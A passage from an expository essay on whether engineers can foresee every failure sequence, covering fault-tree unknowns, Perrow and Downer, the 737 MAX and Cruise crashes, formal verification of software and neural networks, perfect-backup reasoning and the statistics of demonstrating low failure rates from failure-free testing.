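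The independence assumption is debatable, as Everett and Dezfuli acknowledge. A company with poor safety management may have both more known problems and more unknown ones. The total, P_T, is a much bigger difficulty because it cannot come from the tree, which contains only known causes. Everett and Dezfuli take it from engineers' beliefs about similar systems. For example, they think it reasonable to doubt that a new space rocket will fail less than once in 500 launches, because space rockets have never done much better than one failure in 200.

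This works tolerably well for rockets, which have failed often enough to provide a baseline. For an EPR, it raises the dispute between Raju and the regulator again. The total is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year if the right comparison is with American reactors since 1980, and about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year if it is with all commercial reactors. In both cases unknown causes make up around 99 per cent or more of the total, so the manufacturer's calculated 7 × 10⁻⁷ barely affects it.

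The driverless shuttle has the same problem, with less history to draw on. With two computers on one power supply, its known causes give a probability of about 10⁻⁶ that it fails to brake when it must. An engineer who believes that such systems really fail once in 100,000 demands will set P_U at 9 × 10⁻⁶, while a colleague who believes they fail once in 500,000 will set it at 10⁻⁶, and the formula gives no way to determine which value is right.

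Everett and Dezfuli argue that anyone with no belief about the total has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. This seems mistaken. When two teams analyse the same system and each finds hazards that the other missed, they have good reason to suspect that there are others neither team found, even if they don't know how much danger these add.

Experience with the system itself can improve the estimate of the total. Each time the shuttle brakes correctly on demand, it provides a small piece of evidence against frequent failures from any cause, including causes nobody has thought of. This evidence barely affects the estimate from an ordinary fault tree, because a safe journey hardly changes the measured failure rate of a computer or a power supply. In a tree with an unknown-causes branch, the same evidence lowers P_T, mostly by lowering P_U.

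## Whether every failure sequence can be foreseen

An "unknown causes" branch in a fault tree allows for causes the analysts have missed, without identifying them. A larger or more careful team might be able to identify them all, which would make the branch unnecessary. There are three main arguments that no team could ever do this. One is based on the number of combinations, another on the design of certain systems, and the third on the limits of engineering knowledge, so the replies to them differ.

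### Too many combinations

1. An accident can result from several events that are harmless on their own.
2. A large system has more combinations of events than anyone can examine.
3. Therefore, nobody can examine every combination that might cause an accident.

A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts, about 166 million sets of three and about 41 billion sets of four. A team that judged one combination every second, day and night, would finish the pairs in six days and the sets of three in just over five years. The sets of four would take about 1,300 years. The team would actually have more cases to judge than this, because four failures can happen in 24 orders and most parts can fail in more than one way.

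Combinations that are individually negligible can also add up. Suppose only one in a million sets of four is dangerous, and each dangerous set has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing together in a given year. There are then about 41,000 dangerous sets, and the chance that at least one causes an accident is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, close to the calculated frequency of core damage at American reactors.

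But analysts don't have to examine combinations one at a time. If one part's failure is enough to cause the top event of a fault tree, a single minimal cut set covers all 166 million sets of four that include the part. Designers can also reduce the number of combinations that matter. If they divide the 1,000 parts into ten groups of 100 that cannot affect one another, only 39 million sets of four lie within a single group, about a thousandth of the original total.

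There are too many possible failure sequences to search by hand, but a computer can search them using a well-organised model. The computer still cannot find a connection that is missing from the model, such as two groups of parts sharing a hot cabinet.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have such hidden connections no matter how well people run them. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains the reasoning roughly as follows.

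1. Every large system contains small faults, such as stuck valves and blown fuses, and nobody can eliminate them all.
2. If the system's interactions are complex, small faults can combine in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand.
3. If the system is also tightly coupled, each event sets off the next so quickly and automatically that people have little chance to intervene.
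4. Therefore, a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have predicted or prevented.

Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not common. His main example was Three Mile Island. Moisture from a blocked water filter disrupted the valves that controlled the cooling water. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown they were shut. A relief valve then stuck in the wrong position while its indicator showed the right one. Each problem was ordinary, but together they kept the operators from working out what the reactor was doing. Perrow concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

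Both properties have to be present. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since trouble in the sociology department won't immediately spread to physics. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow classed nuclear plants and large aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled. He thought extra safety devices could make such systems less safe by adding interactions.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity makes a system harder to analyse, but they consider Perrow's categories too loose to predict which industries are dangerous. Perrow rated both air travel and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. Mining ranks fairly low on Perrow's chart but has always been dangerous. Perrow also classified whole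 industries, although designs within one industry can differ greatly. Perrow admitted that knowing the accident records may have influenced the classification.

The lack of accidental nuclear detonations is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if they happened once every 20 years on average, there would be a 5 per cent chance of getting through 60 years without one. According to *Learning from accidents* (Moura, Beer and colleagues, 2017), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied close calls with American nuclear weapons and concluded that they supported Perrow's view more than that of his critics.

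Leveson and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that engineers can choose how complex and how tightly coupled a design is. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake before it causes an accident. If some accidents are inevitable, that is because of a particular design and not because of the industry as a whole.

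### Downer's mistaken theories

John Downer, who also studies technology as a sociologist, argues that even a simple part can produce an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

1. Engineers cannot test a machine in every condition it will meet, so they have to choose which conditions matter.
2. They base that choice on theories about how the machine and its surroundings behave.
3. A theory can have good evidence behind it and still be wrong, and until it fails, engineers may have no way to tell it from a correct one.
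4. Therefore, some accidents result from beliefs that engineers had good reason to hold, and no amount of diligence would have prevented them.

Downer calls these epistemic accidents. In April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant was killed. Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a tear would stop at reinforcing straps, and it could tolerate a 40-inch crack. The company had dropped two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the damage stayed small. It had also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's life, without producing a major crack.

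The test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, but the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and made short flights through salty air. Sea water had seeped between its badly bonded sheets of metal. Tiny cracks formed at a row of rivets and suddenly joined into one crack too long for the straps to stop. Engineers had believed such cracks could not grow that far between inspections.

Other old 737s would probably have failed in the same way if investigators had not found the cause, so this was not a coincidence of small faults. Downer therefore expects epistemic accidents to recur until somebody understands them, and to be more common in new kinds of machine. Engineers learn less from Perrow's normal accidents because those depend on coincidences that may never happen again.

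The Aloha accident could probably have been prevented. The industry already knew that defects in some early 737s led to cracks, and investigators criticised the airline's maintenance, although Aloha disputed this. If Boeing had tested an old, corroded and badly bonded fuselage, it might have found the problem. But engineers rely on thousands of assumptions, most of them sound, and they cannot run a special test for each one. They could probably have prevented any particular epistemic accident if they had known which assumption to question, but that doesn't mean they could have prevented them all.

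### Ruling out dangerous states

Leveson and colleagues reply that engineers don't need to know every sequence if they can keep the system out of dangerous states. Engineers do this with safety constraints, which also underlie Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA. One constraint might be that a high-voltage supply must never be on while its access door is open. A switch that cuts the power when the door opens protects a technician whether they forgot the rule, misread a sign or found the door already unlocked.

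The hypothetical shuttle could have a similar constraint that it must never keep moving without power. Its brakes currently engage only on command. If the designers fitted springs that clamp the brakes on, and used power to hold them off, the shuttle would stop after any loss of power, whether from a dead supply, a cut cable or something nobody had considered. The designers would not have to list every sequence that could cut the power.

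Someone still has to think of the constraint. The springs might clamp so hard that a standing passenger falls, and the designers will prevent this only if they have thought of falls as well as collisions. A list of dangerous states is usually much shorter than a list of sequences, but either list can be incomplete.

A constraint can also fail because the system has the wrong information. The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut down the engines once the spacecraft had landed. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced signals that the software treated as a touchdown, so it shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. Leveson and colleagues point out that the legs, engines and software had all met their specifications, but the designers had missed an interaction between them. Engineers who rely on a constraint must therefore also show that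 the system can correctly detect which state it is in.

### Organisations with long safe records

A more optimistic group of researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The best of them are described in *Organizing for Reliability* as "nearly error free". Their staff pay close attention to small failures, train constantly and let whoever has the relevant knowledge act in an emergency. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor can abort a landing. Managers don't need to have predicted every surprise if their staff can respond well to surprises.

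These organisations were safe, but their records don't show that the same habits would work elsewhere. The researchers chose them because they were safe, so they could not tell whether less safe organisations had the same habits. Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations had unusual advantages. They used stable technology they understood almost completely, and the researchers observed the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. A company introducing a new kind of driverless car has neither advantage.

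The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which protects submarines against flooding, is probably the strongest example. In the 45 years to 2009, no submarine was lost to water entering through its hull. But the programme has a narrow purpose, and a flooded submarine cannot carry out any mission, so safety rarely conflicts with the Navy's other aims.

Better management could still prevent many accidents. Moura and colleagues report that organisational problems contributed to 95 per cent of the 238 major accidents in an earlier analysis. Investigators might find similar problems in organisations that have had no accidents, so fixing them might have prevented fewer than 95 per cent of the accidents.

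### Removing the danger, or stopping

The most direct way to deal with unforeseen sequences is to remove whatever makes them dangerous, which is called inherently safe design. If a chemical company replaces a poisonous solvent with a harmless one, nobody has to predict every way the solvent could leak. If the shuttle company halves its vehicle's speed, the energy in a collision falls to a quarter, whatever the cause. These changes usually have drawbacks, because a slower shuttle carries fewer people. Leveson and colleagues give the extreme case of a chemical plant that is never built, which is the safest kind but produces no chemicals.

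Where the danger can't be removed, falling back to a safe state can protect against many causes of failure at once. A train can usually stop. The junior sailor can abort a landing without understanding the whole situation because the aircraft can almost always fly round and try again. Aborting a landing is less safe at a busy airport, where aircraft that did so have come too close to others taking off from a crossing runway. An aircraft can't stop safely in the air, so its designers have to make sure enough of it keeps working to reach a runway.

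### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward on the wings, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the airflow. To counteract this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the tail surface to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. False readings from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The pilots lost control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

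The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's safety assessment in 2019, and a committee of the House of Representatives published a long investigation in 2020. They show how much people knew before the second crash:

| Step | What people knew or had done | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives a false reading | A Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure | Foreseen but misjudged |
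| MCAS pushes the nose down when it shouldn't | Boeing had assessed this and rated it "major" in normal flight, two grades below "catastrophic" | Foreseen but misjudged |
| Several warnings go off at once | Boeing tested false MCAS activation in a simulator, but without the sensor failure that would also set off other warnings | Foreseeable, but Boeing didn't examine it |
| The pilots respond too slowly | In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic | Known and ignored |
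| The aircraft keeps flying after the first crash | The FAA estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime | Known and accepted while Boeing prepared a fix |

Each of these steps could have been foreseen. The "major" rating was especially important because the rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic ones. If Boeing had rated a false activation as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor. The rule was sound, but it didn't apply because Boeing assumed pilots would respond within a few seconds.

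The pilots had a fallback, but a fallback that works early in an emergency may not work a minute later. Two switches cut the electrical power to the motor that moves the tail surface, and the crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash used them and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel to raise the nose. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

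Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once for each steep angle. The redesign also limited MCAS so that pilots could always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. That limit is a constraint in Leveson's sense, because it protects the aircraft against a false activation whatever the cause.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away from a traffic light side by side in San Francisco. A pedestrian was walking across the road ahead of them against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic made her stop in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

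Cruise (2024) published an investigation of a robotaxi crash, including a technical analysis in which the engineering firm Exponent found no contributing hardware or software failure. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used these documents to reconstruct the crash and identify safety lessons missing from them.

The pedestrian's path from one car to the other is the best candidate for an unforeseeable step. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether a car could have tracked her. But almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It did not check whether they would collide, because it checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path. The Cruise car had also accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she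 was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. A designer could decide that a car should slow down near someone stranded in traffic without imagining exactly what might happen next.

She landed in front of the car 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her if it had braked at that moment, although a human driver probably could not have reacted in time. The software sent the braking command about half a second after she landed. Cruise had foreseen obstacles appearing suddenly, but its system took too long to respond to her.

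The worst mistakes came after the collision. The car's laser scanners detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to respond less cautiously to side impacts, by pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error made the software treat its position as unsuitable. These steps were foreseeable, because engineers can work out a car's blind spots from its design and know that maps contain errors, but Cruise misjudged what they could lead to.

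The car had already reached a safe state. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving again, and remote assistants connected to it within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. If Cruise had required the car to stay put until a person had checked the scene, it would not have dragged her, and nobody would have needed to predict the Nissan, the raised leg or the map error. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way.

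Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The defect notice, which NHTSA quotes, describes the danger that the car might pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. This is a much more ordinary danger than the accident. Someone who had tripped in the road could be in that position without another car hitting them first, so the "insane hypothetical" was only one of many ways to reach the same dangerous state.

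A failure sequence that seems absurd to the people designing one car can still be likely to happen in a fleet. Cruise estimated that a similar accident would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*. If each of the 950 vehicles drove 30,000 miles a year, the fleet would have one such accident every four months to three and a half years.

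### No complete list, but not no safety

The Boeing and Cruise accidents give little support to the idea that the worst failures are unforeseeable. However, a step is easier to call foreseeable once the outcome is known. The test pilot's result and the engineer's question date from before the crashes, so they are not products of hindsight. But large companies receive many such warnings, and most may concern problems that never hurt anyone. The Aloha accident is closer to a real surprise, though even there engineers had some of the relevant facts.

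None of the replies refutes the claim that nobody can show a list of failure sequences to be complete. Analysts can show only relative completeness. Constraints, well-trained crews and safe stops can make an omission less dangerous, but they don't show whether there is one.

A system can still be safe when its hazard analysis misses some failure sequences, as long as the missing ones are rare enough in total. The reviewers of the 1975 reactor study argued much the same. Neither Perrow nor Downer shows that such sequences are too frequent. An accident can be "inevitable", in Perrow's word, and still be rare. For example, a failure with a constant rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour will happen eventually, and has a 63 per cent chance of happening within a billion hours. According to Moura and colleagues, Sagan compared Perrow with the optimists and found that both expect major accidents to be very rare.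 In his later book, *Rational Accidents*, Downer even treats civil aviation as a remarkable success. Judging a particular system safe enough, or too dangerous because of its unlisted sequences, requires evidence of how often those sequences occur.

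## Formal proof and the possibility of fault-free software

The surest way to show that a failure is rare enough is to show that it cannot happen. Nobody can do this for a relay, which may wear out at any time, but a program's text determines its response to each input. Engineers can therefore use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what it must do, for every input the stated assumptions allow.

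### A proof about the shuttle's brakes

Suppose the shuttle's braking program receives the distance d, in metres, to the nearest obstacle the sensors report, and the shuttle's speed v, in metres per second. The program then chooses a deceleration.

1. If d is more than 20, it commands no braking.
2. If d is 2 or less, it commands 6 m/s², the strongest braking available.
3. Otherwise, it calculates the deceleration that would stop the shuttle two metres short of the obstacle, which is v² / 2(d − 2). It commands that amount, but never less than 3 m/s² or more than 6.

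The specification is that whenever the sensors report an obstacle within 20 metres, the program commands at least 3 m/s².

The proof has two cases. If d is 2 or less, the command is 6, which is more than 3. If d is more than 2 and no more than 20, step 3 applies, and it never commands less than 3. Division by zero is also impossible, because d − 2 is always greater than zero when the program reaches the division.

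If the computer stores each input as a 16-bit number, there are more than four billion combinations of d and v. The proof covers all of them, whereas a thousand tests would cover less than a millionth. Suppose the programmer had mistakenly written "20 or more" in step 1, so that the shuttle ignored an obstacle at exactly 20 metres. A thousand random tests would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of including that distance. The proof would fail, because the specification requires braking at 20 metres and the program would not command it.

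Proofs about real programs have too many steps for people to check, so engineers use a proof checker such as Rocq or Lean. A small part of the checker, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this makes language models well suited to writing proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof they write. Lean itself has had faults, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages so that users can compare the results. The 1986 experiment with 27 programs is a reason not to treat those kernels as fully independent. Even so, a false theorem would get through only if every kernel accepted the same invalid proof.

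### What the proof leaves out

A program that braked at 6 m/s² for every obstacle within 20 metres would also meet the specification. It would throw standing passengers to the floor even when the obstacle was a plastic bag, but the proof would still be valid because the specification does not mention passengers.

A wrong specification contributed to an accident in Warsaw in 1993, when an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* gives a simplified account. The designers wanted to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, so they required the software to disable it unless pulses from the wheels showed that the wheels were turning. The aircraft aquaplaned on landing, its wheels did not turn, and the software disabled reverse thrust as required. Jackson argues that if the designers had written the requirement in terms of being on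 the ground, they might have questioned whether wheel pulses reliably showed this.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) argues from two sets of premises, the properties of the system and the assumptions about its environment, to the result that people want. Suppose the shuttle must stop before it reaches someone standing 20 metres ahead. The theorem guarantees a braking command of at least 3 m/s². We must also assume that the sensors report the person in time, that the brakes respond at once and deliver what the program commands, and that the shuttle is going no faster than 9 m/s, about 20 miles an hour. It then stops within 9² / (2 × 3) = 13.5 metres. On ice, where the tyres might manage only 1 m/s², it needs 40.5 metres and hits the person, although the program has met its specification throughout.

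A proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, which a correct program could not have prevented. The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor, can also be faulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a newly discovered bug in the compiler for Rust, a language that many programmers choose for its safety. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running many test inputs through a program that engineers had proved correct in Lean. The tests revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code underneath the program.

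The theorem about the shuttle also covers what the program commands but not the timing of those commands. In 1997, a timing fault made the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder restart repeatedly, because a low-priority task was holding up an urgent one. The theorem is also limited to obstacles that the sensors report. The laser scanners on the Cruise robotaxi detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so a proof about how the software responds to a correctly reported pedestrian would not have helped her.

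### A heart pump with eleven weak points

In *Practical Limits on Software Dependability* (2010), Graydon, Knight and Yin examined how far these gaps affect a real project. They had written the software for a prototype heart pump that uses magnets to hold a spinning impeller in place without touching it. The program adjusts the magnets 5,000 times a second, and its requirements allowed no more than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. It had 2,510 lines of SPARK Ada, a programming language designed for verification, plus a short start-up routine. They proved that the main program met a formal specification. They also drew a 348-element diagram of the whole argument that the software was fit for use, then searched the argument for weaknesses.

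They found 11 kinds. The most pervasive was dependence on the requirements being correct, which affected 336 of the 348 elements (97 per cent). A mistake in the requirements would therefore undermine nearly all of the argument, though this figure doesn't measure how likely such a mistake is.

Other weaknesses were more technical. The proof treated the computer's rounded numbers as exact, so it could not show whether the rounding was accurate enough for the pump, though it could reveal an addition where the programmer meant a multiplication. One loop waited for a signal from the hardware, and Graydon and colleagues could not prove that the wait would end, because their tools had no detailed model of the hardware. Only testing could have caught an error by the compiler, but the researchers ran out of resources to finish that testing and analysed the argument as though it were complete.

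They expected time and money to fix the weaknesses caused by immature tools, but not those caused by human error, such as misunderstood requirements. The tools have since improved greatly.

### How far proof reaches now

For many years the best-known verified program was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs from interfering with one another. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and required 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

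In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a kernel similar in size to seL4, in 102 days. The proof is 1.6 million lines long for 6,657 lines of code. AI agents helped write it, while the two researchers designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications. If both researchers worked every day, the project took about seven person-months, far less than seL4 took, although the comparison is rough because the theorems proved about the two kernels differ.

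The xv6 proof also closes several gaps in the heart-pump study. It covers the compiled instructions, so it does not depend on the compiler, and it includes the parts written in assembly language. The instructions run on a detailed model of eight processor cores, shared memory, a disk controller and power cuts. While working on the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6. They also found one in the official model of the processor, which shows that the assumptions beneath a proof can contain faults too.

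Their theorem restricts what the system may output but does not require it to output anything. Such a theorem would be inadequate for a braking program, because a program that freezes before sending a command would still satisfy it. The shuttle's engineers would have to prove that the right command arrives within a deadline.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest project so far, a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem. Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. These tests cover only the data tried, whereas the proofs show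 that the code cannot crash on any data up to a given size.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a proof that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proof applies only to single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover parts of a library that the test programs never use, and it does not rule out wrong output, such as an image library turning every picture upside down.

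Google DeepMind proved a stronger kind of property for the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes 5.3 million lines of Lean that connect the compiled program to a full specification of what it should compute. Encryption suits this approach well because its designers define it mathematically from the start.

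*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. An Anthropic experiment described by Help Net Security gives some idea of how much this matters. Researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four software projects with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was meant to follow. When the model had to infer the rule from the code, it found eight of the bugs by writing informal proofs and 11 by reviewing the code. When the researchers supplied the rule, it found all 21 by writing proofs and 20 by reviewing the code.

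The model may have remembered some of these bugs from its training data, but that would have helped it in both conditions. A stated rule also directs the model to the right part of the program, so the comparison probably exaggerates the value of a specification. Newer models are better at inferring rules, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by code review without being given any rules. However, nobody can infer from a braking program that the vehicle's passengers will be standing unless a programmer has mentioned them.

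### Neural networks

The shuttle's braking program takes a reported obstacle as its input. In most driverless vehicles, a neural network produces at least part of that report. The network's behaviour depends on a very large number of values adjusted by training, called parameters, rather than on rules that a person wrote. Engineers can still prove theorems about the network because it does ordinary arithmetic.

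The usual theorem concerns one recorded picture, x. If the network recognises a pedestrian in it, engineers try to prove that it would still do so after any small change in the brightness of the pixels:

for every picture x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, the score for "pedestrian" is higher than the score for "no pedestrian".

The simplest method carries ranges of values through the network. Suppose one unit calculates 2a − b from two pixels, a and b, and replaces any negative result with zero. If a can vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.1 to 0.3, the result must be between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The verification tool repeats this for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is still above the highest possible score for "no pedestrian", the tool has proved the theorem.

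These ranges soon become too wide, because the method ignores that units share inputs. If two units both equal a, their difference is always zero, but subtracting their ranges gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. More precise tools split the problem into cases, based on whether each unit's sum is positive or negative. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The tools can rule out most of them in large groups, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

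In 2017, researchers proved properties of neural networks with 300 units from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks took only five numbers as input, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could specify how they should behave in the task itself. For example, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. By 2025, the problems in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, included these small networks and an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For image classifiers, though, the specifications allow only tiny changes to the image, often one or two steps on a brightness scale of 255.

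A larger or faster tool would still not prove that the network recognises pedestrians, because that proof would require a formula that picks out, from all possible pictures, exactly those that contain a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, which is why engineers train a network instead. The theorem about a single picture relies on a label given by a person, and extends that label only to pictures that look almost identical. A pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes thousands of pixels by far more than ε. If the network misses someone in the original picture, the tool may prove that it also misses them in all the neighbouring pictures.

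### A backup that may be perfect

Engineers can partly avoid the missing specification by adding a second channel with a simpler task. On the shuttle, a short program could brake as hard as possible whenever a radar detects anything solid within ten metres. Engineers can specify this rule without defining what a pedestrian is, and then prove that the program follows it.

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way to calculate how much such a backup adds to a system's reliability. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) develops the idea and defines a perfect program as one that will never fail in a specific operating environment. Zhao holds that sufficiently simple software can be perfect, but nobody can be certain that it is, so an assessor can only give a probability that it is perfect.

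Let p be the probability that the complex main channel fails on a demand, and let q be the probability that the backup program is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, the two channels cannot both fail. If it is imperfect, we make the pessimistic assumption that it fails every time the main channel does. The probability that both fail on a demand is therefore at most

p × q.

Suppose the shuttle's main channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the backup program is imperfect. The probability that both channels fail is then at most 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶. This bound covers only failures of the backup's software. If both channels use a power supply that fails once in a million demands, the total probability of failure roughly doubles.

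This calculation avoids the mistake of multiplying two programs' failure probabilities, because q concerns whether the backup is perfect, which does not change from one demand to the next. A hard demand therefore cannot make the backup less likely to be perfect.

The assessor's uncertainties about p and q can still be correlated. Suppose the same company built both channels, and the assessor does not know how careful it was. If it was careful, p is 10⁻⁵ and q is 0.001. If it was careless, p is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and q is 0.019. If both possibilities are equally likely, the averages are again 10⁻⁴ and 0.01, but the average of p × q is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, nearly twice the product of the averages. With more extreme beliefs, multiplying the averages can produce a much larger error, so it is safer to have a different company build the backup.

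The formula also covers only the failure to brake. A radar can mistake a metal drain cover for an obstacle, and the backup would then brake hard even if its program were perfect. The method suits reactor protection better than it suits the shuttle, because an unnecessary reactor shutdown mostly costs the owner money, whereas unnecessary braking can injure a standing passenger.

Justifying q is the hardest part. An assessor could list every way in which a proved program might still be imperfect and give each a probability. For example, there might be a 0.6 per cent chance that the specification is wrong, a 0.3 per cent chance that the model of the hardware is wrong and a 0.1 per cent chance that the proof checker accepted an invalid proof. The chance that at least one of these is true cannot exceed the sum of the three figures, 1 per cent, whether or not the problems are related. But each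 figure is a judgement, and the list may be incomplete.

A record of similar programs would be better evidence. Zhao distinguishes an assessor's confidence that one program is perfect from the proportion of perfect programs in a population. To support a figure of 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a company would need about 300 comparable programs, all of them perfect. Few companies have built that many, and none could be sure that a program that had not yet failed was perfect. Zhao therefore also considers a weaker property, "quasi-perfection", which allows the backup to fail, but only extremely rarely. Here q becomes the probability that the backup is not quasi-perfect. If a quasi-perfect backup fails at most once in ten million demands, the limit for the shuttle rises only from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

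## Testing and failure-free operation: how small a failure rate can be demonstrated

Engineers cannot prove that a neural network recognises pedestrians, because nobody can write the specification, but they can run the whole system and count its failures. At the failure rates that standards require, they will usually count none, so they need to know how low a failure rate they can infer from a failure-free run.

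### The 3/t rule

Suppose the shuttle runs for 1,000 hours without a failure. If its true failure rate were one in 100 hours, it would have had only a 1 in 22,000 chance of running that long without a failure, so a rate that high is hardly credible. If the true rate were one in 1,000 hours, the chance would have been 37 per cent, so we can't rule that rate out.

In general, a system with a constant failure rate λ gets through t hours without a failure with probability e^(−λt). Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would have produced the observed result less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives

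λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3 / t.

The shuttle's 1,000 hours therefore rule out any rate above 3 per 1,000 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. The confidence level means that a shuttle with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in 95 or more of 100 such tests. It is not the probability that the shuttle is good enough. If one failure occurs in a test of t hours, the limit rises to about 4.7/t.

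| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours | With one system | With 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The IEC 61508 standard includes the same arithmetic. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce its table in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The table requires 3 billion failure-free hours at SIL 4.

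The rule also works for demands. A run of n demands without a failure rules out failure probabilities above 3/n. To show that the shuttle fails to brake no more than once in 10,000 demands, its makers need about 30,000 demands without a failure. At 500 demands a day, one shuttle would reach that number in two months.

### Testing and repairing

Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing. They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

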